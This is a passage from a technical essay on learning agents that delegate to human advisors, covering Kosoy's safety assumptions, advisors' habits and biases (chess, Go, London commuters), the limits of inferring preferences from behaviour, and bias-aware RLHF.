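A lower threshold only delays when the agent drops H1. With η = 0.0001, the agent makes 88 delegations, which take about 70,000 rounds on average instead of 1,100.

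The agent stays safe because it only takes a, but it has no way to notice a problem. The owner also takes a during delegations, so the reward is 0.5 in every round. H2 predicted each of these observations with probability 1. The agent's log would be the same if b really were a trap and the owner were right to avoid it.

### Why silence counts as evidence

Someone who joins a laboratory and never sees anybody open a certain valve will reasonably suspect that opening it is dangerous. This suspicion assumes that people would sometimes open the valve if it were harmless and useful. The support condition lets Kosoy's agent make the same assumption about its advisor. If b were the only optimal action, a sane advisor would take it at least sometimes, so a long run without b is evidence that b isn't optimal.

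The designer can't simply remove this assumption, because without it the agent could never rule out b by watching the advisor. Suppose the designer adds a third hypothesis, H3, in which b is harmless but the advisor never takes it. The theorem doesn't allow H3, since H3's advisor isn't ε-sane. The agent would drop H1 as before, but it could never distinguish H2 from H3. If b is its candidate action under H3, it will delegate forever, which earns no extra reward and wastes the owner's time. Still, people are much more likely to notice a robot that keeps asking the same question than one that earns only half the reward.

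An audit can reveal the failure if it examines more than the rewards and accidents in the log. The agent can record why it dropped each hypothesis. It was right to drop a hypothesis that gave zero probability to something it then saw. If a hypothesis gradually lost probability because the advisor never took some action, the case for dropping it depends on the designer's guess about how often the advisor would have taken that action. The auditor should collect the actions that the agent gave up on for this second reason and review them separately.

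The simplest next step is to ask the owner why they never take b. They may know that the robot would fall, or they may never have thought of b, and the agent can't tell which from the owner's choices alone. An engineer may also be able to try b on a spare robot, or in a simulator that models the effects of b accurately.

The auditor can also test the 10% figure in states where engineers already know that a safe action is better than the owner's usual one. If the owner never takes the better action in 29 observations of one such state, a probability of 10% is implausible there, and the designer should doubt the figure elsewhere too.

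### Why a deterministic expert is easy to copy

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, without seeing any rewards. A deterministic expert is an advantage here. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a method that takes a set of candidate policies and picks the one under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. They assume that the set includes the expert's policy, but that policy need not be good.

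They measure the learner's shortfall, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let M be the number of candidates, n the number of demonstrations and R the largest total reward in a demonstration. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ)/n

With R = 1, 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, about 850 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, and 8,500 guarantee one below 0.01. For a stochastic expert, the bound has an additional term of order √(σ² ln(M/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect future reward. Making this term ten times smaller takes 100 times as many demonstrations. The term is zero for a deterministic expert because σ² = 0.

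The reason is much the same as in Kosoy's setting. One observed action can rule out a candidate that would never take it. But the learner needs about 1,100 observations to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, an expert who turns left 50% of the time from one who does so 55% of the time.

The gap between deterministic and random experts grows with the length of the task. Suppose each of H rounds can give a reward of up to 1, and the number of candidates doesn't grow with H. To keep the total shortfall in reward constant, a learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H if the expert is deterministic, but up to H² if the expert is random. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general, even if the learner can consult the expert during practice.

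These results compare the learner with the expert, while Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy. A program that copies the owner who always takes action a has zero shortfall, so it imitates perfectly. Kosoy's agent ends up behaving the same way and loses half a unit of reward per round. A company that has trained its demonstrators to do every task in one standard way may therefore have excellent data for imitation but poor advisors for an agent meant to surpass them.

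### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model can be a deterministic or a random advisor, depending on a setting called the *temperature*, T. The model gives each possible continuation a probability. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks a continuation at random using these new probabilities. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At temperature zero the program instead always picks the most likely continuation.

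Suppose a model chooses among a safe habitual action, a better one and a fatal one, and that each action is a single continuation. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. Other temperatures change them as follows:

| Temperature | Habitual action | Better action | Fatal action | Chance that the fatal action comes before the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 24% |
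| 1 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | neither ever comes |

Raising the temperature makes the better action nine times as likely, but it makes the fatal one 28 times as likely. Lowering it to 0.5 greatly improves the odds that the agent will see the better action first, though it then takes nearly 10,000 delegations on average. A person wouldn't answer that many times, but a language model might. Lowering the temperature helps only because the model assigns the better action a higher probability than the fatal one, and it would worsen the odds if the fatal action were likelier. None of the temperatures in the table gives an ε-sane advisor, because at each one the model either sometimes produces the fatal action or never produces the optimal one.

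Many users set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, but this can remove most of a model's value as a source of examples. Qwen3-14B-Base solved most of its competition problems only because it had up to 1,024 different attempts at each. At temperature zero, every attempt would give the same answer.

Training can narrow a model's choices even if the temperature stays the same. This happened in tests by Wu and colleagues, where the problems one model could no longer solve after reinforcement learning outnumbered those it became able to solve. A designer who wants a language model as an advisor should therefore estimate ε with the same model version, temperature and question wording that the agent will use.

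### Better moves that chess experts don't see

People also settle on one answer, and skill doesn't reliably prevent it. Psychologists call it *Einstellung* when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, measured this effect in 34 strong chess players, from Candidate Masters, about three standard deviations above the average rated player, to Grand Masters.

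Each player saw a position with two ways to force checkmate. The smothered mate, a famous pattern, took five moves, and a less familiar mate took three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. They then moved one bishop so that only the three-move mate worked, and showed this version to the players who had missed that mate.

| Group | Players | Found the shorter mate | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
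|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |

All these experts could find the shorter mate, but most missed it while the familiar one was available. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the version with only one solution. It was solved by 63% of players two standard deviations above the average and 13% of those one standard deviation above. The familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations, a gap at which the weaker player has almost no chance of winning a game.

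The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. A designer who asks experts to estimate ε for their colleagues could get estimates that are just as far off.

Asking the advisor to look again may not help much either. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a later experiment that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. After finding the smothered mate, these players said, and sincerely believed, they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. An advisor's assurance that there is nothing better is weak evidence if the advisor already has a good answer in mind.

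The mate problem is a mild case, because both solutions win the game and copying the longer one would only delay the agent's win slightly. But Bilalić and colleagues also used positions in which the familiar move gave a clear advantage and a less familiar move gave a greater one, and the loss of performance was similar.

Experts seem much better at avoiding a familiar move when it is a blunder than when it is good but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared the two kinds of position. All the experts avoided the blunder, as did most of the novices, but only some of the experts found the best move when the familiar one was good. An advisor who avoids blunders but misses the best move can meet Kosoy's safety requirement and fail the support condition.

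These experiments show that a strong player can miss a move for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Each player's probability of finding the better move could still be above zero, because each saw the mate position only once, and a result of 0 out of 11 is compatible with a success rate of up to 24%.

### Commuters who changed their route for good

A habit can also survive hundreds of repetitions when people would lose very little by trying something else. In February 2014 a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the 270 stations on the London Underground for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used electronic ticket records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. They included only people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day of the four-week period and on at least one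 strike day.

If these commuters had already been using their best routes, they should all have gone back to them after the strike. Larcom and colleagues looked at people who had used the same pair of stations on all ten working days before the strike. On the last day of the study, the share using different stations was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed routes because of the strike than among the rest.

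This figure depends on how the researchers define the group affected by the strike. People who changed their route during the strike may already have been more flexible. The difference is 2.6 points if the affected group is everyone whose usual station closed, and it can be as low as 1.2 if the group is defined by unusual journey times. The researchers prefer the highest figure because the other definitions put many affected people in the comparison group. Even the lowest figure means that some people had been repeating an inferior choice.

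One reason is that the Underground map distorts distances. Commuters in areas where the map is less accurate were more likely to change their routes after the strike. The average gain was small, about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey, but that average includes everyone who went back to their old route. The researchers calculate that commuters who were weighing costs and benefits sensibly would have stuck to their routes only if trying another for a single day had cost them more than £380.

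A commuter is an example of a safe advisor with a fixed habit. No ordinary route is a trap, since someone who tries a slow one can switch back the next day. An agent that learned from these commuters before the strike would have seen them use the same stations every morning and, under Kosoy's assumptions, would have taken this as evidence against the alternatives.

### Go before and after strong AI

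Professional Go players, as a group, seem to have been missing better moves. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, which simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs became available.

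Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. They weren't just memorising KataGo's moves, since move quality improved even among the 60% or so of their moves that differed from its choice. Quality also improved between the 21st and 50th moves, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

Comparing periods can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a related natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* gives better evidence that they did. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

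The 66 flat years may matter more to a designer than the improvement. Professionals had strong reasons to look for better moves, and they played one another and studied one another's games for decades. An agent that consulted every professional in the world in 2015 could still have missed some of the moves that became common a few years later.

The data also show why the old habits were reasonable. Before strong AI, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points. Players who forced themselves to try new moves in 2010 would probably have played worse. Later players benefited from having a program that could show them which new moves were good.

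Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found that AI had a modest and short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, and that the diversity of openings has recently declined. These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, who looked at the first 60 moves, because Beheim concentrated on the first two. But together the two studies suggest that players who learn from the same programs may end up with a new set of shared habits.

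### Optimal by the advisor's beliefs

An advisor can avoid the best action not only out of habit but also because they mistakenly believe it is dangerous. Kosoy deals with mistaken beliefs in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where only the advisor sees the rewards. The advisor may be uncertain about the world and assign a probability to each way it could be. Their choices must be β-rational given these probabilities, so the action they take most often must be the best one according to their beliefs.

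The agent must also consider the advisor's beliefs *calibrated*. If it learned that the advisor was 99% sure that b is a trap, it would be 99% sure too. Kosoy proves that under these conditions a sufficiently patient agent achieves nearly the highest possible expected value, calculated using the advisor's own probabilities.

Suppose the owner is 99% sure that b is a trap. Then b has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 under the owner's beliefs, compared with 0.5 for a. The agent learns to take a and stays with it. If b is in fact harmless, the agent loses half the available reward forever, but this still counts as a success under the theorem, because a was the best choice given the owner's beliefs.

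Kosoy argues that nobody can expect more than this. If taking b is the only way to find out whether it is a trap, the agent can rely only on the advisor's opinion. An agent that overruled the owner would do well if the owner was mistaken, but would destroy itself if the owner was right.

The agent can do better if it can safely find out whether b is a trap. Suppose it can roll a ball down the slope behind b and see whether the ball breaks. The possible worlds are then *learnable*, meaning that one agent can approach the best possible value in all of them. Kosoy shows that the agent then approaches the best value in every world that the advisor considers possible. If the owner is 99% sure that b is a trap, there is still a 1% chance that it is safe, and a patient agent will use one round to test it with the ball. If the owner is completely certain that b is a trap but it is actually safe,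 the theorem does not cover the true world, and the agent has no reason to check.

Calibration is a strong assumption about people. An owner who says "99%" and is wrong 30% of the time is miscalibrated, but this does no harm in the example, because a is the better choice as long as b is a trap more than half the time. If the owner is wrong 60% of the time, b has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.5, but the agent will still take a.

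The theorem doesn't cover habits. The chess experts wanted the shortest mate and recognised it when it was the only mate left, so missing it was a mistake by their own standards. That makes habits easier to correct than mistaken beliefs, because a designer can draw attention to the better action instead of having to provide evidence.

### Getting better actions into the advisor's support

One remedy is to use several advisors with different habits. Suppose nine out of ten owners always take a and the tenth always takes b. If the agent sends each request to a randomly chosen owner, it will see b 10% of the time, as H1 predicts. Choosing randomly for each request matters because if one owner handles all the requests for a month, the agent may drop H1 before it reaches the tenth owner.

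In the chess experiment, about 15 Masters would be enough for a 95% chance that at least one of them finds the shorter mate. The calculation assumes that players miss it independently, which is doubtful for people who learned from the same books and teachers. Beheim describes a Go move that was increasingly popular in the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor compared with the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional games, so consulting more professionals after that would not have turned it up.

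A larger group also makes the safety requirement harder to meet, because a single advisor who takes a dangerous action can lead Kosoy's agent to treat that action as safe. If each advisor has a 1% chance of having a dangerous habit, a group of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one advisor who does. The designer should choose people with different training and check each person's safety separately.

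Another remedy is to remove the habitual action for a while, as the strike did in London and the moved bishop did on the chessboard. With the bishop moved, every expert who had missed the shorter mate found it. Some of the old habit may remain, though, since Bilalić and colleagues report that these players took 78 seconds on average to find it, while similar players who had never seen the position with two solutions took 37.

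Withholding a can also be extremely dangerous, because if b is a trap and the agent offers nothing else, the owner has to take b and destroy the robot. The designer must therefore leave at least one action that somebody knows to be safe, or let the owner refuse. If the owner takes b when a is unavailable, the agent learns that b is harmless, and if the owner refuses, the agent has a reason to think it isn't. The agent can learn more from one such question than from 44 ordinary delegations to an owner who always takes a.

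If an engineer can certify that b is safe, the agent doesn't need the owner. It can try b, see the reward and decide, as it does with slot machines. It loses only some short-term reward by experimenting this way. The strike added about 4.5 minutes to the average affected journey, or 18 minutes over two days of return trips. At an average gain of 40 seconds a day, the commuters as a group made up this time in 27 working days.

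The designer can also show the advisor an alternative and ask whether it is good. This works particularly well for habits, because people can often judge an option they wouldn't have thought of. The improvement in Go is encouraging, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an effort to find other ideas that a game-playing program uses and people don't know, so that people can learn them.

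The Go players' program was already better than they were, but an agent that is still learning lacks that authority, and its suggestions will include some traps. An owner's error rate in everyday use is a poor guide to how well they will judge these suggestions, because it comes from choosing among actions they know. If the owner wrongly approves 1% of dangerous suggestions and the agent makes 200 dangerous suggestions, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 87%. The designer should test the owner on suggestions engineers know are dangerous, and begin with the few actions that the agent has given up on only because nobody ever took them.

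## Systematically biased advisors

An advisor with a fixed habit never takes the better action. Other advisors take it occasionally but favour a worse one. This bias is systematic because the errors go the same way, so they don't average out over more observations as random errors would. Kosoy's agent copes surprisingly well with an advisor who usually picks the worse of two safe actions, but it has no defence against one who misjudges what is dangerous.

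### An advisor who is right 5% of the time

Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 per round, action b gives 1, and both are safe. A noisy advisor takes b 55% of the time, and a biased one takes it 5% of the time. An agent that can't see the rewards might assume that the advisor's more frequent choice is the better one. With the noisy advisor, the agent needs about 270 observations to have a 95% chance of picking b. With the biased advisor, it will almost certainly pick a after only 11 observations, and more observations make this mistake more likely.

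The agent also becomes extremely confident that a, the worse action, is better. Suppose it assumes that the advisor takes the better action 95% of the time. Each choice of a then multiplies the odds that a is better by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each choice of b divides them by 19. In a typical run of 20 choices, the advisor takes a 19 times and b once, so even odds become 19¹⁸ to 1, or about 10²³ to 1, in favour of a. An agent that uses the Boltzmann formula also wrongly concludes that a is worth ln 19/β more than b.

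Kosoy's agent sees the rewards but doesn't know at first whether b is safe. Under H1, b is harmless and the advisor takes it 5% of the time. Under H2, b is a trap and the advisor never takes it. The agent can therefore rule out H2 once it sees the advisor take b. If H1 is true, this takes 20 delegations on average, and there is a 95% chance that it happens within 59. With η = 0.01, the agent rejects H1 only if the advisor doesn't take b in 90 delegations, which happens about 1% of the time under H1. Otherwise, the agent takes b every round after first seeing the advisor take it, and earns 1 a round, while the advisor earns 0.525.

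The two agents draw opposite conclusions because Kosoy's agent uses the advisor's choices only to learn what is safe. The advisor's bias slows that agent somewhat but doesn't mislead it.

The designer still has to allow for the bias when writing H1. If H1 used 50% instead of 5%, the agent would have a 70% chance of dropping it after seven delegations.

The agent that can't see rewards makes a mistake that is common in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a program that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour and has unlimited data is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies only if, in every state, the optimal actions are the ones the person takes most often. An advisor who takes the better of two actions 49% of the time therefore misleads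 such a program just as surely as one who takes it 5% of the time.

### Random mistakes and misleading ones

An experiment with simulated slot machines shows how much the direction of the errors matters. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that was given 500 possible descriptions of 50 machines. Only one description was true. Before playing, the learner saw a list of an expert's payouts. It didn't know which machines the expert had used, but assumed that every payout came from the best one.

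The experiments included two kinds of bad expert. A mistaken expert used the best machine with a fixed probability and otherwise picked another at random. An adversarial expert mixed true payouts with payouts that pointed to one false description, chosen because it would lead the learner to a very poor machine.

Even the worst mistaken expert left the learner no worse off than if it had seen no payouts. When the expert was right more often, the learner's average regret fell to zero, though much more slowly than with a perfect expert. But when the expert was adversarial and few of the payouts were genuine, the learner started with higher regret than a learner with no information.

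The learner comes to believe the description that best fits the payouts. Random mistakes don't fit any false description well, so the learner still settles on the true one if the expert is right often enough. The adversary's payouts, however, all support the same false description. If the share of misleading payouts exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the learner becomes confident in that false description and its regret grows linearly. Consistent errors from a biased advisor can have the same effect, even if the advisor isn't hostile.

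Random mistakes can also do lasting harm if the learner treats them as impossible. In another test, the expert used the best of 20 machines half the time and a random one otherwise. The best machine always paid exactly the same amount, so a single payout of a different amount made a trusting learner rule out the true description, and its regret stayed high. A learner that also estimated how often the expert used each machine came to rely on its own experience instead.

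None of these machines was a trap, so the learners lost only reward.

### Biases about danger

Suppose a shortcut past the stairs saves the robot one round but carries a 0.5% chance of a fall that destroys it. For an owner who plans with γ = 0.999, one round's reward is worth 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall loses all future reward, so a 0.5% chance of one lowers the expected value by 0.005, five times what the shortcut gains. An owner who estimates the risk correctly will avoid the shortcut.

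*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives formulas for people who misjudge such risks. An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With ω = 3, the factor is about 20 for safe arrival and 1 for the fall, so the 0.5% risk looks like 1 in 4,000. This owner puts the expected loss at only 0.00025 and takes the shortcut whenever it is available. Someone with an *illusion of control* overestimates their power over random events. Their formula raises each probability to a power n before rescaling. With n = 2, the same risk looks like 1 in 40,000.

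These owners violate the safety condition of ε-sanity, and delegating more often increases the danger. If the agent delegates 50 times at the start of the shortcut, the chance of at least one fall is 22%. The agent also treats the shortcut as safe after seeing the owner use it once, as it would after a single slip. If it then takes the shortcut 500 times alone, the chance of at least one fall is 92%.

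Being more careful doesn't help this owner either. A noisy advisor with a higher β makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but an optimist takes the shortcut more reliably because they think it is the better action.

Delayed harm is even harder to notice. Suppose a new robot's motor will seize for good after 1,000 rounds unless it is oiled for one round before its first run. An owner who plans with γ = 0.99 skips the oiling, because everything after the motor seizes has a total weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, while the round saved is worth 0.01. For an agent with γ = 0.9999, skipping it loses about 90% of the total value. The agent won't learn this by watching the owner, because nothing goes wrong for the first 1,000 rounds.

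People can also underrate large losses. In one of Chan and colleagues' formulas, based on Kahneman and Tversky's work, a loss of r feels like c × ln(1 + r), where c measures how much the person dislikes losses. A loss of 1,000 then feels only about ten times as bad as a loss of 1. A person who judges this way would rather accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000 than lose 1 for certain, although the average loss from the gamble is ten times as large. A higher c doesn't change this choice, because it multiplies both losses equally.

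Other biases only reduce the agent's reward. With ω = −3, a 0.5% risk looks like 9%, so a pessimist will avoid many actions worth trying. If the possible setback is temporary, avoiding these actions lowers reward but doesn't lead the agent into a trap. The table shows the usual harm from each bias.

| Bias | Typical behaviour | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a familiar safe action | Seldom takes a better one | Value |
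| Pessimism | Avoids good actions with small, temporary risks | Value |
| Short-sightedness about rewards | Never starts a plan that pays off late | Value |
| Short-sightedness about harm | Skips precautions | Safety |
| Optimism or illusion of control | Accepts a small chance of ruin | Safety |
| Insensitivity to the size of losses | Treats ruin as little worse than a setback | Safety |

An advisor biased toward lower-value actions slows the agent's learning. If the bias keeps the advisor from ever taking the better action, the agent may never learn to take it. The agent remains safe in both cases. If the advisor is biased toward unsafe actions, the theorem no longer applies.

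### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent can't work out an advisor's biases from a record of the advisor's behavior, however long, without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, but an observer sees only the resulting policy.

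Three kinds of owner would behave identically and keep taking the shortcut: one who dislikes falls but underestimates the risk, one who knows the risk but cares a great deal about saving time, and even one who wants the robot to fall but is bad at arranging it.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour, and the proof takes one line. For a given policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, so every reward function explains the behaviour perfectly when combined with this planner. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every state can't rule out any reward function. An agent that acts on its best guess about the reward could have regret of at least half the worst possible.

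A natural reply is that scientists face this problem all the time and solve it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by running one on the other, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd explanations are about as short as that:

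- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each state, and plans only one step ahead.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and tries to get as much penalty as possible.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours these explanations at least as much as the true one. The paper conjectures that the true explanation is considerably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias in every situation.

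Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take the true explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity can't tell an observer whether someone is competently pursuing a goal or failing at the opposite one. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be very short.)

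Kosoy's 2019 agent already knows the reward function, so it doesn't have to infer what the advisor wants. But when the advisor never takes an action, the agent faces a similar ambiguity about whether that action is dangerous, which only the assumption of ε-sanity resolves. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour *normative*, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

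### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Most programs that learn from a person's behaviour assume a particular model of that person. No such model is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error in the model does.

Skalse and Abate proved that, with unlimited data, a program that assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, as long as the person has one β for all states. If the person's β varies from state to state, the program still finds the best policy but may rank the others wrongly. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm, but their data were limited.

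An error in the discount factor can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that if the program's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and they describe functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. In 2022 they had thought that a small error in the discount factor would presumably lead to only a small error in the inferred reward.

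If the program assumes γ = 0.99, it could add a bonus of 990 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 one round later. Discounted by 0.99, the penalty is also worth 990, so the two cancel. The predicted behaviour stays the same, and the data therefore cannot rule out these extra terms. But if the true discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and each visit to the kitchen brings a net gain of 10. A robot that gets a reward of 1 per round for cleaning would then keep running in and out of the kitchen. If the error in γ were ten times smaller, a bonus and penalty ten times larger would have the same effect.

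The same problem arises if the program is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. Small errors in the observed choices can matter too. An owner who takes action *a* 50.1% of the time and action *b* 49.9% of the time seems to prefer *a* slightly, and a tiny counting error would reverse the inferred preference. That may not matter if the owner hardly cares which action is taken, but an owner who cares a lot and chooses extremely noisily could produce the same record.

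These are worst cases, and the kitchen example depends on extremely large rewards. A designer who knows that no room is worth more than 1 a round can exclude such rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may help, but the limits must not exclude the true reward function. They also suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data, as Kosoy's 2019 agent does by also observing its rewards.

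### Modelling the bias

If the designer knows which biases to expect, the agent can include them in its model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015. Their method, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, infers a person's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as short-sightedness and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person is most impatient about delays that start right away.

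Hyperbolic discounting can be recognised by the way preferences reverse over time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later takes $100 at once instead of waiting a day for $110. Suppose this person divides a reward t days away by 1 + 0.2t. A month ahead, the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so waiting looks better. When the day comes, they are worth $100 and $91.67. An ordinary discount factor would keep the ratio between the two values constant, so a program that assumes one could not explain the reversal, while a program with the right model could use the reversal to estimate the bias.

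Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. They simulated people with biases of various kinds and strengths in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A program that was given the exact bias used up to 30 observed actions to calculate how likely each reward function was.

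With 30 actions, every type of bias except the one based on Kahneman and Tversky had at least one strength at which the program learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 worked best. Similar effects appeared in a small grid world and a driving simulation. A rational driver behaved the same way whether they preferred high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver revealed their preference by starting to overtake on the right if they liked speed and staying in lane if they preferred to go slowly.

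This helps an agent learn what people want, but it doesn't make a biased advisor safer. Optimism was the most informative bias in these experiments, and it also leads people into traps. Knowing about the bias helps the robot interpret its owner's decision to take the shortcut, but the robot may still fall while the owner is in control.

Chan and colleagues report that the program did much worse when it treated a biased person as merely noisy, and that it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, an agent that initially gives the truth a probability of 50% lowers it to 1 in 6,860 after seeing the 5% advisor take action a three times. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise, so the designer may not need to measure a bias exactly.

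Assuming the wrong type of bias can be harmful, though. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several long nights. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

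Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their simulated people moved around small grids with rewards and penalties, where a move sometimes went sideways by accident. Overconfident people took the shortest route along the edge of a penalty area, and underconfident ones made long detours. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how each type of person planned. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this also required extra assumptions. All versions of the method assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version was also given the true rewards for some of the tasks, and another assumed that people were close to optimal.

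Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the benefit, even when the network knew some of the rewards. A slightly wrong model with exact planning did better overall. The researchers expected the method to improve with better neural planners, so this drawback may be temporary, but the method would still need extra assumptions.

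The assumption that some tasks have known rewards is probably the most practical of these assumptions for designers with a real advisor, because they can set up situations where they know the best action and see how the advisor departs from it.

### Giving less weight to biased judgements

Instead of modelling each bias, a program can try to recognise biased judgements and learn less from them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced each preference. The program then sets

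β = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (c − D)))

where c is a cut-off and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, a preference with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.018. Early in training, three biased preferences together then have only about a twentieth of the influence of one sound preference.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.8%, because the model learned the bias. Training with a variable β raised it to 67.6%. When the annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with a variable β was still correct 53.5% of the time.

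The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. The program also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge's verdicts were consistently reversed. These labels and the judge's own training supply the outside knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

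Lowering β can weaken a misleading judgement but not reverse it. The method worked because a quarter of the preferences were sound and the judge could usually identify them. If the annotators had always preferred the biased answer, the judge's opinion would have been the only thing to learn from.

An agent that delegates could use a similar judge to decide how much to trust each of the advisor's choices, which might stop the agent from copying the shortcut. But the judge would have to evaluate each choice before the advisor acts on it, because giving a choice less weight after the robot has fallen doesn't undo the damage.

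### Telling bias from noise in an advisor's record

The designer can't separate bias from noise using only a record of the advisor's choices, and also needs some states in which engineers know the best action. For those states, Skalse and Abate's condition suggests checking whether the advisor takes the best action more often than any other. Suppose there are two actions and the advisor takes the better one once in 20 observations. An advisor with at least a 50% chance of choosing the better action each time would do that badly at most about once in 50,000 such records, so this is almost certainly a bias. If the advisor takes the better action 8 times in 20, the designer can't tell yet, because an advisor who chose by tossing a coin would do at least that badly 25% of the time.

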